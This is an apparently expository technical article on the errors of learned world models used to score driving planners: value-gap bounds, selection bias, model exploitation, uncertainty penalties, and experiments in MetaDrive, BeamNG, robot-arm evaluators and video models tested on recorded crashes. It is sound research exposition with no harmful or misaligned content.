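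$$\big|V^{\pi}_{M}-V^{\pi}_{\hat M}\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

For the same numbers, the newer limit is about 49.7. The two limits are close when the error is small. At $\epsilon_T=0.002$, the older one is 9.9 and the newer one is 9.0. At $\epsilon_T=0.04$, the older one is 198, almost twice the largest possible value, while the newer one is about 66.

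Lobel and Parr also prove that nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions, by constructing a case that reaches it exactly. In driving terms, suppose a car earns one point for every step without a crash. In reality it has a 1% chance of crashing at each step and earns nothing after a crash, but in the model it never crashes. The modelled value is 100 and the real value is about 50.3. An error of one percentage point in the crash probability roughly doubles the estimated value because the car faces the same risk at every step.

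Longer tests therefore allow larger errors in the value estimate. Lobel and Parr derive a version of the bound for a fixed number of steps without discounting. At $\epsilon_T=0.02$, it limits the error to about 0.44 points out of 10 (4% of the maximum) for a ten-step rollout, and to about 25 out of 80 (31%) for 80 steps, which is eight seconds at ten steps a second. Luo and colleagues say this growth is why some researchers who train policies in learned models keep rollouts below about ten steps. Developers of driving tests have less freedom to shorten rollouts, because the consequences of a bad decision may take several seconds to appear.

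But these limits describe the worst case, and the actual value gap can be much smaller. In the invented example, the largest $L_1$ error is 0.36 and a step's reward can range over about 1,000 points, so the fixed-length formula limits the value gap to about 94,000 points. The actual gap is 0.18. The formula allows for a conflict at every step and a new loss of 1,000 points each time, whereas in the example conflicts are rare and a trip can crash only once. When the limit is this large, the largest error alone is not enough to tell whether a simulator is good or bad.

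### What a limit on the average error guarantees

Developers rarely know the largest error over all states and actions. They can measure an average over recorded driving, and Luo and colleagues present a second version of the lemma that uses one. It measures differences by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and infinite if the first allows something that the second rules out. If $\epsilon_m$ limits the model's average divergence over the recorded data, $\epsilon_\pi$ limits the divergence of the tested planner from the recorded drivers in any state, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward,

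$$\big|V^{\pi}_{M}-V^{\pi}_{\hat M}\big|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_m}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

A better model reduces only the first term. The second depends on how differently the planner drives from the recorded drivers, and even a small difference can make it large. If the recorded drivers carry on in 1% of conflicts and the planner does so in 2%, the divergence is only about 0.004. But with $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest reward of 1, the second term is about 1,770, while the largest possible value is 100. If the planner takes an action that no recorded driver took, the term is infinite.

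Dann and colleagues express the same dependence through a *coverage constant* $\kappa$, chosen so that the planner's occupancy of every state and action is at most $\kappa$ times the share of the data devoted to it. The limit on the value gap is then

$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(M,\hat M)\big]$$

where TV is the total variation distance. If human drivers behaved like the assertive planner in only one conflict in a thousand, $\kappa$ would have to be a thousand times larger than if they always drove like it. If they never did, no finite $\kappa$ exists and the guarantee disappears, however small the average error on the recordings.

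Data from the planner's own driving would remove the coverage problem, but the average loss would still be a weak guarantee of an accurate value estimate. In the invented example, the model's error adds about 0.000003 per step to the training loss along the assertive planner's trips. This added loss is a KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to the square root of half that divergence. From this average alone, developers could conclude only that the error in the value estimate is below about 122 points, but the planners' real values differ by 0.09. To guarantee an error below 0.09, they would have to show that the model's loss was within about 1.6 trillionths of the lowest possible, a difference too small for any practical test to measure.

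Some methods for simplifying a model have the same problem. *Off-policy Model-based Learning under Unknown Factored Dynamics* (Hallak, Schnitzler and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm that decides which variables a transition model needs. It adds a variable if knowing it changes the predicted probabilities enough, and it considers only combinations that occur often enough in the data. This reduces the data needed in problems such as online advertising, where most of the many variables have little influence. In driving, a pedestrian's gaze might decide the outcome of a conflict, but the algorithm could still leave it out because the recordings contain too few conflicts.

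### Why the best-scoring planner is usually overrated

So far the planner has been fixed before anyone looks at its score. In practice, developers score many versions and keep the best, which introduces a further bias. Let $\hat V^{\pi}$ be the simulated score of planner $\pi$, and suppose the simulator is fair in the sense that each planner's score is right on average over all the errors the simulator might have had. Whatever the errors happen to be, the highest score is at least as high as that of the planner that is really best. Taking averages gives

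$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi}\hat V^{\pi}\Big]\ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V^{\pi}\big]=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}$$

By Jensen's inequality, the winning score is too high on average, or at best exactly right, even though no individual score is biased. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the *simulation optimisation bias* and analyse it for robots trained in simulation. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) analyses the same effect in data-driven decisions generally and calls it the *optimizer's curse*.

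If ten equally good planners have scores with independent, normally distributed errors, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true performance. With a hundred planners, the excess is about 2.5 standard deviations. Real versions of a planner resemble each other and share a simulator, so their errors are correlated and the excess is smaller. If the errors were identical, the ranking would be right and choosing the top scorer would add no further bias. The errors differ when versions handle conflicts differently, because each version then depends on a different part of the model.

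Selection also affects which errors developers discover. If the simulator underestimates a planner's performance, developers drop the planner and probably never find out about the error. They keep a planner whose performance is overestimated, and the error shows up on the road.

Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected bias cannot grow, and normally shrinks, as developers average scores over more simulators with randomly varied physical properties, such as masses and friction. But their proof assumes that the simulators match reality on average. Twenty traffic models trained on the same recordings may all share an error because the recordings contain no examples of a driver who does not brake, and averaging the models would not remove that error.

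Training a planner inside the simulator is a more powerful form of selection, because the planner can change how often it reaches situations where the model is wrong. Scoring well this way is called *model exploitation*. It requires no intention, since the training procedure keeps whatever raises the score. Suppose the assertive planner's gain of 0.1 a trip comes entirely from conflicts, at 100 points each, because it never gives way. Each conflict is then worth $100-0.02\times1000=+80$ points in the model but $100-0.2\times1000=-100$ in reality. Further training would favour routes and speeds that lead to more conflicts. If conflicts became ten times as common, the modelled value would rise from 0.08 to 0.8 a trip while the real value fell from −0.1 to −1.0. The gap between the two values would grow tenfold even though the model's error in each conflict stayed the same.

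Lobel and Parr show that if a developer chooses the planner that scores best in the model, the real loss compared with the truly best planner is at most the sum of the two planners' value errors. In the original example, the errors are 0.18 for the assertive planner and zero for the cautious one, and the real loss is 0.09. So a ranking of two planners is correct if their simulated scores differ by more than the sum of their errors. Applying this rule requires an upper limit on each planner's error, including that of the new planner, which nobody has driven yet.

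### Training the model against its worst policy

Dann and colleagues argue that developers should train a simulator to withstand this kind of search. They propose the objective

$$\min_{\hat M}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big|V^{\pi}_{M}-V^{\pi}_{\hat M}\big|$$

This is a *minimax* problem, a game between two players. One player looks for the policy whose real and simulated values differ most under a given model, and the other adjusts the model to minimize this largest difference. If the two planners in the invented example were the only policies, the model's score would be 0.18, the error for the assertive planner. Correct predictions for the cautious planner, or for the other 99,999 steps in 100,000, would not improve that score.

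Searching all policies for the largest value gap is difficult, so Dann and colleagues replace it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The policy acts in the real world, but its reward at each step is the size of the model's error there. They measure the error by *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn the modelled distribution into the real one. If $V^{*}_{\text{err}}$ is the most discounted error that any policy can collect, then

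$$\max_{\pi}\big|V^{\pi}_{M}-V^{\pi}_{\hat M}\big|\ \le\ \gamma\,L\,V^{*}_{\text{err}}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the modelled value can change as the state changes.

The training loop uses a second network, the critic, which learns to tell real transitions from modelled ones and so estimates where the model is wrong. A policy then learns to reach those places, and the researchers record what really happens there and retrain the model on the new data. In one demonstration, an agent has to cross a wall through a narrow gap where a strong wind pushes it off course. Random movement produced little data from the gap, and the first model predicted the wind badly. The critic identified the area, the next rounds of sampling concentrated on it, and the final model captured the wind's effect.

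The method did not always make the model more accurate on average. On a simulated pendulum whose training data under-represented the most difficult movements, it cut the error on those movements from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised the average error, the usual measure, from 0.055 to 0.076.

Dann and colleagues call the link between the two problems a duality, and at one point an equivalence, but they prove only an upper limit. The policy that collects the most model error may not have the largest value gap. In their television example, if the model leaves out the static, a policy could collect a large error by staying in front of the screen, although the static does not affect any value. In their implementation, they therefore add the ordinary task reward to the error reward, so that the policy stays reasonably competent and does not, for instance, spend its time exploring how a robot moves after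 it has fallen over.

The theorem also fits crashes poorly, because it requires the value to change gradually with the state, and a collision makes the value jump. If one centimetre separates a near miss from a crash with a 1,000-point penalty, $L$ is at least 100,000 points per metre, and the limit is too loose to be useful. If the full penalty applies at the instant of contact, no finite $L$ exists.

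The largest obstacle for driving is that the error-seeking policy has to act in the real world. In a robotics laboratory this may break some equipment, but on a public road the policy would steer a car toward the situations its simulator predicts worst, which are likely to include pedestrians stepping out in front of it. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes researchers can choose where to collect data. They suggest that reweighting a fixed dataset might work instead, but they did not investigate this, and reweighting cannot add actions that no recorded driver took.

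## Experiments in which the true value is known

The exact formula for the value gap contains the real transition probabilities, which nobody knows for a public road. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a conventional simulator in place of reality. They record driving in the simulator, train a transition model on the recordings, and run the same policy in the simulator and the learned model. The policy's score in the simulator gives the true value, as precisely as computing time allows, and the difference between the two scores is the learned model's error. Some experiments measure only part of this difference, such as the error in the reward at each step, or how well a policy trained inside the model drives outside it.

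This design shows how errors grow during a rollout, whether they raise or lower the score, and whether policies come to rely on them. It can't show how accurate a learned model would be on real roads. Road users in a conventional simulator usually follow programmed rules, which a network may learn from much less data than it would need for people. If no simulated pedestrian freezes, a model that never predicts freezing will show no error from that omission. Simulator recordings can also include as many crashes as researchers want, so they need not have the survivorship bias of road logs.

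### Errors when the actions are fixed

*Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the driving simulator MetaDrive in place of the real world. The ego vehicle drives round a series of bends on a multi-lane highway with about 30 other vehicles per kilometre. It receives a small camera image, 120 lidar distances and five numbers about its own motion. If it collides or leaves the road, it loses 40 points and the run ends. It gains 10 points for reaching the end, plus points for progress and speed, and loses some for straying from the centre of the lane.

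The learned model compresses each observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers meant to keep what matters for driving. It uses this state and the chosen action to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the run ends. To measure its errors, the researchers sampled 512 recorded trajectories, started the model from the same states and gave it the actions the car had taken. The mean absolute error in the reward rose from 0.855 at the first predicted step to 3.698 at the fifth. If the model's only mistakes were missing or inventing 40-point penalties, an error of 3.698 would mean a mistake in about 9% of predictions.

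Li and colleagues also compared the predicted and real latent states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It fell from 0.438 at the first step to 0.371 at the fifth. They interpret this as evidence that the model stays consistent with MetaDrive over short periods. However, most of the mismatch was already present after the first step, when the similarity was far below 1.

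The distribution of predicted rewards shows that the model was too pessimistic, which a mean absolute error cannot show. The model matched the common rewards near zero but gave too much probability to large negative ones, so it overpredicted crashes and departures from the road. The paper attributes this overprediction to the small number of real examples but does not quantify it.

This may seem surprising, since survivorship bias makes a model expect safe endings. But when an outcome is rare, even unbiased confusion makes it look more common. Suppose that 0.1% of situations of some kind end in a crash, and that the model predicts the wrong ending 1% of the time, whichever ending is correct. Its predicted crash rate is

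$$0.001\times0.99+0.999\times0.01\approx0.011$$

or about eleven times the true rate. For every crash that the model could mistake for a safe ending, there are 999 safe endings that it could mistake for a crash.

Small samples can cause errors in both directions. If the true crash probability is 1% and the recordings contain 20 independent visits, counting crashes gives an estimate of zero 82% of the time. Otherwise the estimate is at least 5%, or five times the true value. The estimates would be right on average over many datasets, but developers usually have only one.

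The direction of the error also depends on who was driving in the recordings. Li and colleagues' recordings came from a policy learning by trial and error, with no safety driver to prevent its crashes. Human driving logs contain almost no crashes, which is why the pessimism in MetaDrive is compatible with the optimism that video models show on crash footage. Failures were also much more common in this experiment than on real roads. On a road network about three times as long as the training one, the finished policy had 1.56 collisions and 1.37 departures from the road per kilometre, or one failure about every 340 metres.

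### Errors when the policy chooses the actions

A policy trained on a model's predictions can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, which it can't do when its actions are fixed. Dreamer-SAC combines real MetaDrive steps with short model rollouts that start from recorded states, and Li and colleagues varied the length of these rollouts. Without rollouts, the policy learned to stand still to avoid penalties and had an average return of −2.6. Five-step rollouts raised the average return to 371.4, but 20-step rollouts raised it only to 285.6.

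The policy's *critic*, the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates with 20-step rollouts, even though the car drove worse than with five-step rollouts. Li and colleagues conclude that long rollouts lead to overestimated values. Their evidence is indirect because they do not compare the critic's estimates with the discounted rewards the same policy later received. The longer rollouts also raised the ratio of generated to real training steps from 5:1 to 20:1, so rollout length may not be the only cause.

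The same model can underestimate the value of recorded actions while overestimating the value of the actions a policy chooses. It may predict too much danger for most actions but too little for a few. A policy that picks the action with the highest predicted value will tend to pick one of those few, which is the selection effect behind model exploitation.

DreamerV3, an earlier method, trains its policy entirely on generated rollouts. Li and colleagues suspect that this policy exploited model errors, learning to drive aggressively because the model misrepresented dangerous situations. On the longer roads, it averaged 39.7 km/h and had 2.88 collisions per kilometre, compared with 25.5 km/h and 1.56 collisions per kilometre for Dreamer-SAC. But when Li and colleagues removed the real steps from Dreamer-SAC's policy training, its return fell only from 371.4 to 347.5. Training purely on generated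 data therefore explains little of the gap between the two methods, which also use different learning algorithms.

An older study, *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019), has much clearer evidence. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun trained a model on 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings from a stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with 5,596 vehicle trajectories and about two million transitions. The model predicts a simplified overhead picture of the cars and lane markings around the ego vehicle. The researchers then trained a policy to minimise a predicted penalty for driving too close to other cars or over lane markings.

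The researchers used log replay to stand in for reality. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the road segment without colliding or leaving the road.

| Policy | Predicted cost | Model's uncertainty | Mean distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on predicted cost alone | 0.05 | 1081.2 | 14.9 m | 0% |
| Trained with an uncertainty penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |

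A developer who ranked these policies by predicted cost would have chosen the one that never reached the end. A car that kept its speed and direction did better, succeeding in 16.2% of runs. Replay makes the test harder because the surrounding cars do not try to avoid a collision, but both cars faced that difficulty.

### Penalising uncertainty

The second policy in the table minimised

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[C(\hat s_{t+i})+\lambda\,U(\hat s_{t+i})\Big]$$

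where $C$ is the driving cost of a predicted state, $U$ is the model's uncertainty about it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Henaff and colleagues estimate $U$ by *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network. They repeat a prediction with different parts switched off and add up the variances of the results. In familiar situations the predictions should agree, and far from the training data they should differ. The repeated predictions share the same random draw for the traffic, so the penalty targets epistemic uncertainty and leaves ordinary randomness alone.

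With the penalty, longer rollouts improved the policies considerably, whereas in Dreamer-SAC, extending rollouts beyond five steps did not. Longer rollouts let the training procedure detect actions that look familiar at first but lead to unfamiliar states several steps later.

Henaff and colleagues also found an error that the penalty does not address directly. During training, their model receives a random variable meant to represent whatever the current state and the action cannot explain, and a second network infers this variable from the true next state. The model can therefore treat some effects of the driver's action as chance, and a policy trained in it would learn too little about the effects of braking or steering. The researchers sometimes replaced the inferred variable with a random one, which forced the model to rely on the action. Success rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, although the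 second figure varied by about three points between runs.

An uncertainty penalty helps only if the model's uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong. Henaff and colleagues acknowledge that their family of methods can underestimate uncertainty. If every version of the network learned from the same biased recordings to predict that the pedestrian at the van will wait, their predictions would hardly differ, and the policy would receive almost no penalty for driving on.

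The penalty could also mislead developers if they applied it to a test score. Few recorded drivers braked to a standstill at the van, so the model may be uncertain about what happens when a planner does. The planner's score would then fall even if stopping were the safest choice. The penalty is therefore more useful as a warning that a score is based on little data than as a correction to the score.

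Dreamer-SAC limits exploitation in other ways: it keeps rollouts to five steps, includes real data, and trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. With one-step rollouts, adding real data raised the return from 167.3 to 226.2, a much larger gain than with five-step rollouts. The paper does not test the effect of the second critic separately.

### The choice of vehicle model

In Henaff and colleagues' experiment, the largest errors probably concerned traffic in unfamiliar situations. The ego vehicle's motion is easier to measure, but the choice of model can still change the result of a safety test. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) used BeamNG.tech, a simulator with detailed tyre and vehicle-body physics, in place of the real world. A person drove in it for eight hours, half on asphalt and half on roads that switched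 between asphalt and ice.

The researchers used these recordings to train several models of how the car responds to the pedals and steering. The simplest is a bicycle model with learned pedal and steering responses. A second uses tyre and drivetrain equations, and a network estimates their uncertain values within physical limits. The third is a transformer, a general-purpose neural network for sequences, with no built-in physics. They trained a policy for each model to follow planned paths in GPUDrive, a simulator that uses recorded Waymo scenes. GPUDrive ran about 6,000 steps per second, compared with two in BeamNG.tech.

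| Vehicle model | Position error after one second | Success rate | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.54 m | 91.72% | 0.87% | 1.65% |
| Physics-constrained | 0.33 m | 92.07% | 0.54% | 1.65% |
| Transformer | 0.21 m | 94.42% | 1.67% | 2.12% |

These results are for dry asphalt in 150 recorded scenes. The transformer made the most accurate predictions, and its policy had the highest success rate, but also about three times the collision rate of the policy trained with the physics-constrained model. Gu and colleagues conclude that the transformer misses physical details the policy needs to drive safely. The results can't establish this, because they scored each policy in the same vehicle model they trained it in. The transformer might have led to a worse policy, or it might have predicted crashes that the other models missed. Running all three policies in all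 three models would distinguish these explanations, and running the same scenes in BeamNG.tech would show which collision rate was right.

On icy turns, the choice of model made an even larger difference. The test used 200 turning scenes in which the road was icy from the third second onwards. The policy trained with a transformer that received the surface type succeeded in 39.0% of them, while the policy trained with the physics-constrained model and a learned correction for the surface succeeded in 19.5%. Both policies had trained on asphalt and ice. The paper reports success rates and tracking errors for these turns, but no collision or off-road rates.

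Gu and colleagues then returned both policies to BeamNG.tech and tested them on a race track with seven patches of ice. The policy from the physics-constrained model covered 83.4% of the track before losing control, compared with 58.7% for the transformer's policy. The advantage that the transformer's policy had in the learned model therefore did not extend to distance driven in the reference simulator. This is not a strict reversal of the ranking, because the two tests used different roads and measures, and the transformer's policy kept closer to the intended heading.

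On the dry track, all the policies finished the lap, but the transformer's policy made steering corrections more than four times as large as those of the physics-constrained model's policy. Gu and colleagues suggest that the transformer's policy had learned to exploit small errors in the transformer, but they did not test this.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the policy a label identifying the surface it was on. The policy trained with the physics-constrained model covered only 28.8% of the icy track with the label, compared with 83.4% without it, although the label should have helped. The researchers attribute this to the policy using the label to rely on the learned model's version of ice, which differed from ice in BeamNG.tech. Without the label, they explain, the policy had to react to the car's sideways speed and rotation, which remained informative when the model was wrong.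 The policy trained with the transformer covered 53.5% with the label and 58.7% without it, a much smaller difference.

### Collecting data where errors matter

If average accuracy is a poor guide to a model's usefulness, researchers can try to reduce the errors that matter most. Dann and colleagues' method sends a policy to wherever the model predicts worst. They tested it on five standard control problems, from a pendulum to a simulated running animal. None involves driving, but each has regions where the motion changes abruptly, such as where a foot hits the ground or a joint reaches its limit. The researchers deliberately under-represented these regions in the initial training data.

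In the sensitive regions, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 compared with a model trained in the usual way on the initial data. It also reduced the average error by a factor of 1.35 to 1.73 in every problem except the pendulum.

Part of this gain probably came from additional data. The new method could collect transitions wherever it found large errors, while the comparison model had only the initial recordings. For the running animal, the comparison model's error was only slightly higher in the sensitive regions (0.235) than on average (0.232). The new method reduced both errors by about the same factor, which suggests that it improved accuracy generally rather than mainly where data were sparse.

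A second experiment was fairer because each method collected its own data, taking a million steps in the original environment. The usual method collected data while trying to earn the task reward, whereas Dann and colleagues' method also looked for prediction errors. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each learned simulator and tested it in the original environment. Policies trained in the usual method's simulator failed in three of four tasks and succeeded only at balancing a pole on a cart. Those trained in the other simulator came close to the best possible performance in all four. This supports collecting data where the model is wrong, when it is safe to do so.

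### Learned evaluators for robot arms

Robot-arm researchers have scored the same policies in both a learned model and a reference simulator. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four policies on three two-armed tasks in the physics simulator RoboTwin 2.0, for 240 episodes in total. They then gave the recorded actions to two video-generating world models, Ctrl-World and their own DreamTrue. People who did not know which model had produced each video judged whether the task had succeeded.

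The real success rate was 40%. Ctrl-World's videos showed success in 45.4% of episodes, with 26 failures that appeared as successes and 13 successes that appeared as failures. The overestimate was largest for weak policies. The researchers' fitted line maps a real success rate of 10% to about 18% in Ctrl-World, and 90% to about 91%.

Even a model without an optimistic bias would somewhat inflate the success rates of weak policies, because they have more failures to misjudge. A model that misjudged 10% of successes and 10% of failures would also raise a 10% success rate to 18%. But it would lower a 90% success rate to 82%, and Ctrl-World did not underestimate strong policies like this. Li and colleagues attribute the optimism to training data dominated by successful demonstrations. Driving logs have a similar survivorship bias.

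DreamTrue's developers altered recorded arm movements so that some grasps might miss, and trained the model to avoid physically implausible results, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. In the comparison, DreamTrue's estimate of the overall success rate was only 0.42 percentage points too high. However, the developers of one of the two models ran the comparison, and DreamTrue's training data included recordings from RoboTwin 2.0. Because the actions were fixed, no policy could respond to an error in the generated images.

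When a policy does respond, the model has to continue from its own earlier output. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) found that objects could lose their shape within seconds as errors accumulated. They trained Ctrl-World further on its own rollouts, and the correlation between its policy scores and real-robot results rose from 0.796 to 0.822 across three tasks and three policies. Both the gain and the sample are small. Correlation also would not reveal uniform inflation, since adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged.

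*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared seven video models with real-robot outcomes, using more than 324,000 generated rollout segments. A model's reliability as an evaluator depended more on whether it followed the robot's actions consistently over a long rollout than on how realistic its images looked.

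## Tests of video-generating driving models on recorded crashes

A recording of a real crash shows what followed a specific action in a specific scene, so researchers can start a driving model shortly before the impact, give it the path the car took, and check whether the generated video shows the crash. A group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison did this in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a preprint dated November 2026. They tested Vista and GEM, two public video models from 2024 and 2025, and their own model, which they had retrained on accident footage.

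### One hundred crashes

The researchers chose 100 crashes from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos, all involving the camera car. For each crash, they started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. Each model received a single image from that moment and the camera car's path, but no information about how anyone else would move. It generated one video of 25 frames, about four seconds long. People who did not know which model had produced a video judged whether it showed a collision. The researchers ran the same test on 150 clips without a crash, 50 from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes, a research dataset of routine city driving.

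| Model | Crash generated, starting 0.5 s before a real one | False crashes, ordinary MM-AU clips | False crashes, nuScenes clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |
| Retrained model | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |

Vista and GEM generated more crashes as the starting point moved closer to the impact, but their crash rates stayed low. With 100 scenes, the 95% intervals for the first column are about 5–16% for Vista, 7–20% for GEM and 78–91% for the retrained model, so chance cannot explain the gap. Uncertainty about the distant future is also a poor explanation, because the impact was only half a second away.

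However, a still image does not show how fast a van is crossing the road, so all three models could only estimate the speeds of other vehicles from their training data. The training data for Vista and GEM contained almost no crashes.

### How the generated videos avoided the crash

For the predictions that started 0.5 seconds before impact, the labellers also recorded how each crash-free video avoided the collision.

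| What the video shows | Which prediction is wrong |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle leaves the path it was given, for example by stopping early | The ego vehicle's own motion |
| The vehicles move at similar speeds so the gap never closes, or the scene freezes or degrades | Either |
| The other road user changes speed or direction in time | The other road user's behaviour |
| The other road user fades from view | Whether the other road user is still there |

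The most common of these outcomes for both Vista and GEM was the camera car leaving its path. Together with unchanging gaps and frozen scenes, it accounted for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes. Changes in other road users' behaviour and disappearances accounted for only about a quarter. In one recorded crash, a van crossed the camera car's path and the two collided. In Vista's video the van vanished, and in GEM's the camera car stopped.

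When the ego vehicle stops in the generated video but the requested path continues, the model has predicted the result of a different action. A planner that failed to brake would be scored as if it had braked, so its simulated score would be too high, even if the prediction would be correct for a braking car. Developers can detect this error by comparing the path in the video with the path they requested, as Yang and colleagues did for ReSim. They cannot check other road users this way, because the model is not given paths for them.

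The paths in this experiment may have affected the results. Dashcam videos come without position measurements, so the researchers estimated each path from the images. They gave the models four points from it, the first about 0.8 seconds after the start of the prediction. When the prediction starts 0.5 seconds before a crash, all four points show where the car was after the impact. A car that hits something usually slows abruptly, and the retrained model may have learned to predict a crash partly from the path, since its training data included thousands of crash clips with such paths. Vista may have treated the same slowing as ordinary braking. The preprint reports no test of this, so the 86% may overstate how well the retrained model recognises danger in the image.

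### Retraining on accident footage

The retrained model starts from Stable Video Diffusion, a general-purpose video generator. The researchers trained it further on 7,700 clips from nuScenes and 7,939 from MM-AU, of which 6,194 showed crashes. They repeated clips of turns five times because most of the footage showed cars driving straight or stopping. As a result, crashes made up about 41% of the training samples, far more than in real driving.

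They also changed the loss so that other road users count for more. The new loss multiplies the squared error at each location $i$ in frame $t$ by

$$W_{t,i}=1+q_t\,\bar A_{t,i}$$

where $\bar A_{t,i}$ is larger in places that correspond to boxes drawn around other road users, and $q_t$ is 1 if the model receives those boxes for that frame and 0 otherwise. The background keeps a weight of one, so the model still learns to generate the rest of the scene.

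The researchers compared models with and without the extra weight, but only on how closely generated road users followed specified movements. The weight helped for both vehicles and pedestrians, and more for pedestrians. The preprint gives no crash results for a model trained with only the accident footage or only the changed loss, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement on crashes.

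In a separate use of the model, developers specify how other road users move. In 158 nuScenes scenes, the researchers edited the path of a vehicle or pedestrian to create or avoid a conflict. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.96 for vehicles and 0.84 for pedestrians, so each extra metre of requested sideways movement produced about 84 cm of pedestrian movement in the video. The missing 16 cm could turn a glancing impact into a near miss. Even if the model followed every path exactly, the developers would still have to decide how often a pedestrian takes that path.

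### False crashes

The retrained model generated a crash in four of the 50 ordinary MM-AU clips (8%, with a 95% interval of about 3–19%). These clips have the same dashcam look as the crash footage, so the gap between 8% and 86% suggests that the model does not simply predict a crash whenever it receives a dashcam image. No model generated a crash in more than 1% of the nuScenes clips. The retrained model's image quality in ordinary driving was similar to or better than that of the other models.

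But even a small false-crash rate matters if developers want to estimate how often a planner crashes. If a share $p$ of scenes really end in a crash, the model generates a crash in a share

$$q=pR+(1-p)F$$

where $R$ is the share of real crashes it reproduces and $F$ is its false-crash rate. Suppose 5% of some kind of conflict end in a crash. With the MM-AU figures, Vista would generate crashes in about 2.4% of the conflicts and the retrained model in about 11.9%. Retraining would therefore replace an estimate of half the true rate with one of more than double.

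The rarer crashes are, the larger the overestimate becomes, which is the effect that could explain Dreamer-SAC's overpredicted failures. Developers could try to correct for it by solving the equation for $p$:

$$p=\frac{q-F}{R-F}$$

But they would need to know the false-crash rate far more precisely than to the nearest percentage point, and 100 clips cannot provide that.

The experiment also leaves out near misses. All the accident scenes ended in a collision, and the ordinary MM-AU clips came from the earliest part of a video, before anything went wrong. A model that generated a crash whenever another road user was close could do well on both kinds of clip. Researchers would need to test the retrained model on recorded crashes and near misses to find out whether it can distinguish them.

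### Choosing between two trajectories

A model with inaccurate crash rates can still be useful for comparing actions. In the preprint's second set of experiments, each model generated one video for each of two possible paths, and a fixed formula chose between them:

$$R=S\times\frac{5T+5P+2C}{12}$$

$T$ is higher the longer the car keeps at least a metre of clearance, $P$ rewards appropriate progress and $C$ rewards comfort. The safety factor $S$ is 1 if the car never comes within half a metre of anyone. If it comes that close after $t$ seconds, $S$ is $t/8$, so doing so after one second reduces the score by seven eighths.

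Missing a conflict distorts this score in two ways. The dangerous path avoids the safety penalty, and the progress term gives credit for moving ahead instead of slowing down. That term gives credit for slowing down only if the model's own video of the car carrying on shows danger.

The researchers first applied the formula to NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded scenes. They selected 200 scenes in which one of two driving policies scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Each policy succeeded in half of the scenes. Using Vista's videos to choose between the policies gave an average score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the retrained model and 0.959 for always choosing the better policy.

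A coin toss would have scored between 0.48 and 0.58, depending on how badly the failed paths scored. By the same reasoning, Vista led to the right choice in roughly 58–66% of scenes and the retrained model in 77–82%. The retrained model was clearly better, but it still led to the wrong path in about one scene in five. The right answers come from NAVSIM's evaluator, in which other road users don't react to the car, so the test does not show which path would be safer on a real road.

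In the other experiment, the group drove a research van along a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy across its path on a wheeled cart. The six trials varied the dummy's clothes, the presence of snow, and whether the dummy emerged from in front of or behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the researchers selected five images from before the dummy began to cross and five from when the human driver was responding. For each image, the choice was between continuing and braking, and the driver's action counted as correct.

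Before the dummy started crossing, Vista's videos led to the correct choice in all 30 cases, and the retrained model's videos did so in 27. Once the dummy was crossing, Vista's videos led to braking in only 9 of 30 cases, while the retrained model's videos led to braking in all 30. In one example, the dummy in Vista's video stayed at about the same distance from the van, so carrying on scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59. With the retrained model, carrying on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98.

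The retrained model made all three of its errors on the last image before the dummy moved, when it favoured braking too early. Braking early might have been the better choice, because the dummy was about to emerge from behind a parked vehicle. The scoring could not show this because it always counted the human driver's choice as correct.

These trials are useful because the images were real and came from a vehicle that had contributed no training data, and because the path for carrying on contained no traces of a crash. But the 60 images come from only six crossings, and the van approached at 2–4 metres per second. Generating one video took about 23 seconds, so the researchers ran the models on recorded images afterwards, and the van didn't act on the choices.

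All the results come from a single front camera, so a cyclist approaching from the side may not appear in the image. The crash results also depend on labellers' judgement of whether two vehicles touched, and the preprint does not report how often the labellers agreed. The retrained model had a further advantage on the accident footage because it had been trained on other videos from the same collection.

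### The same bias in a different kind of model

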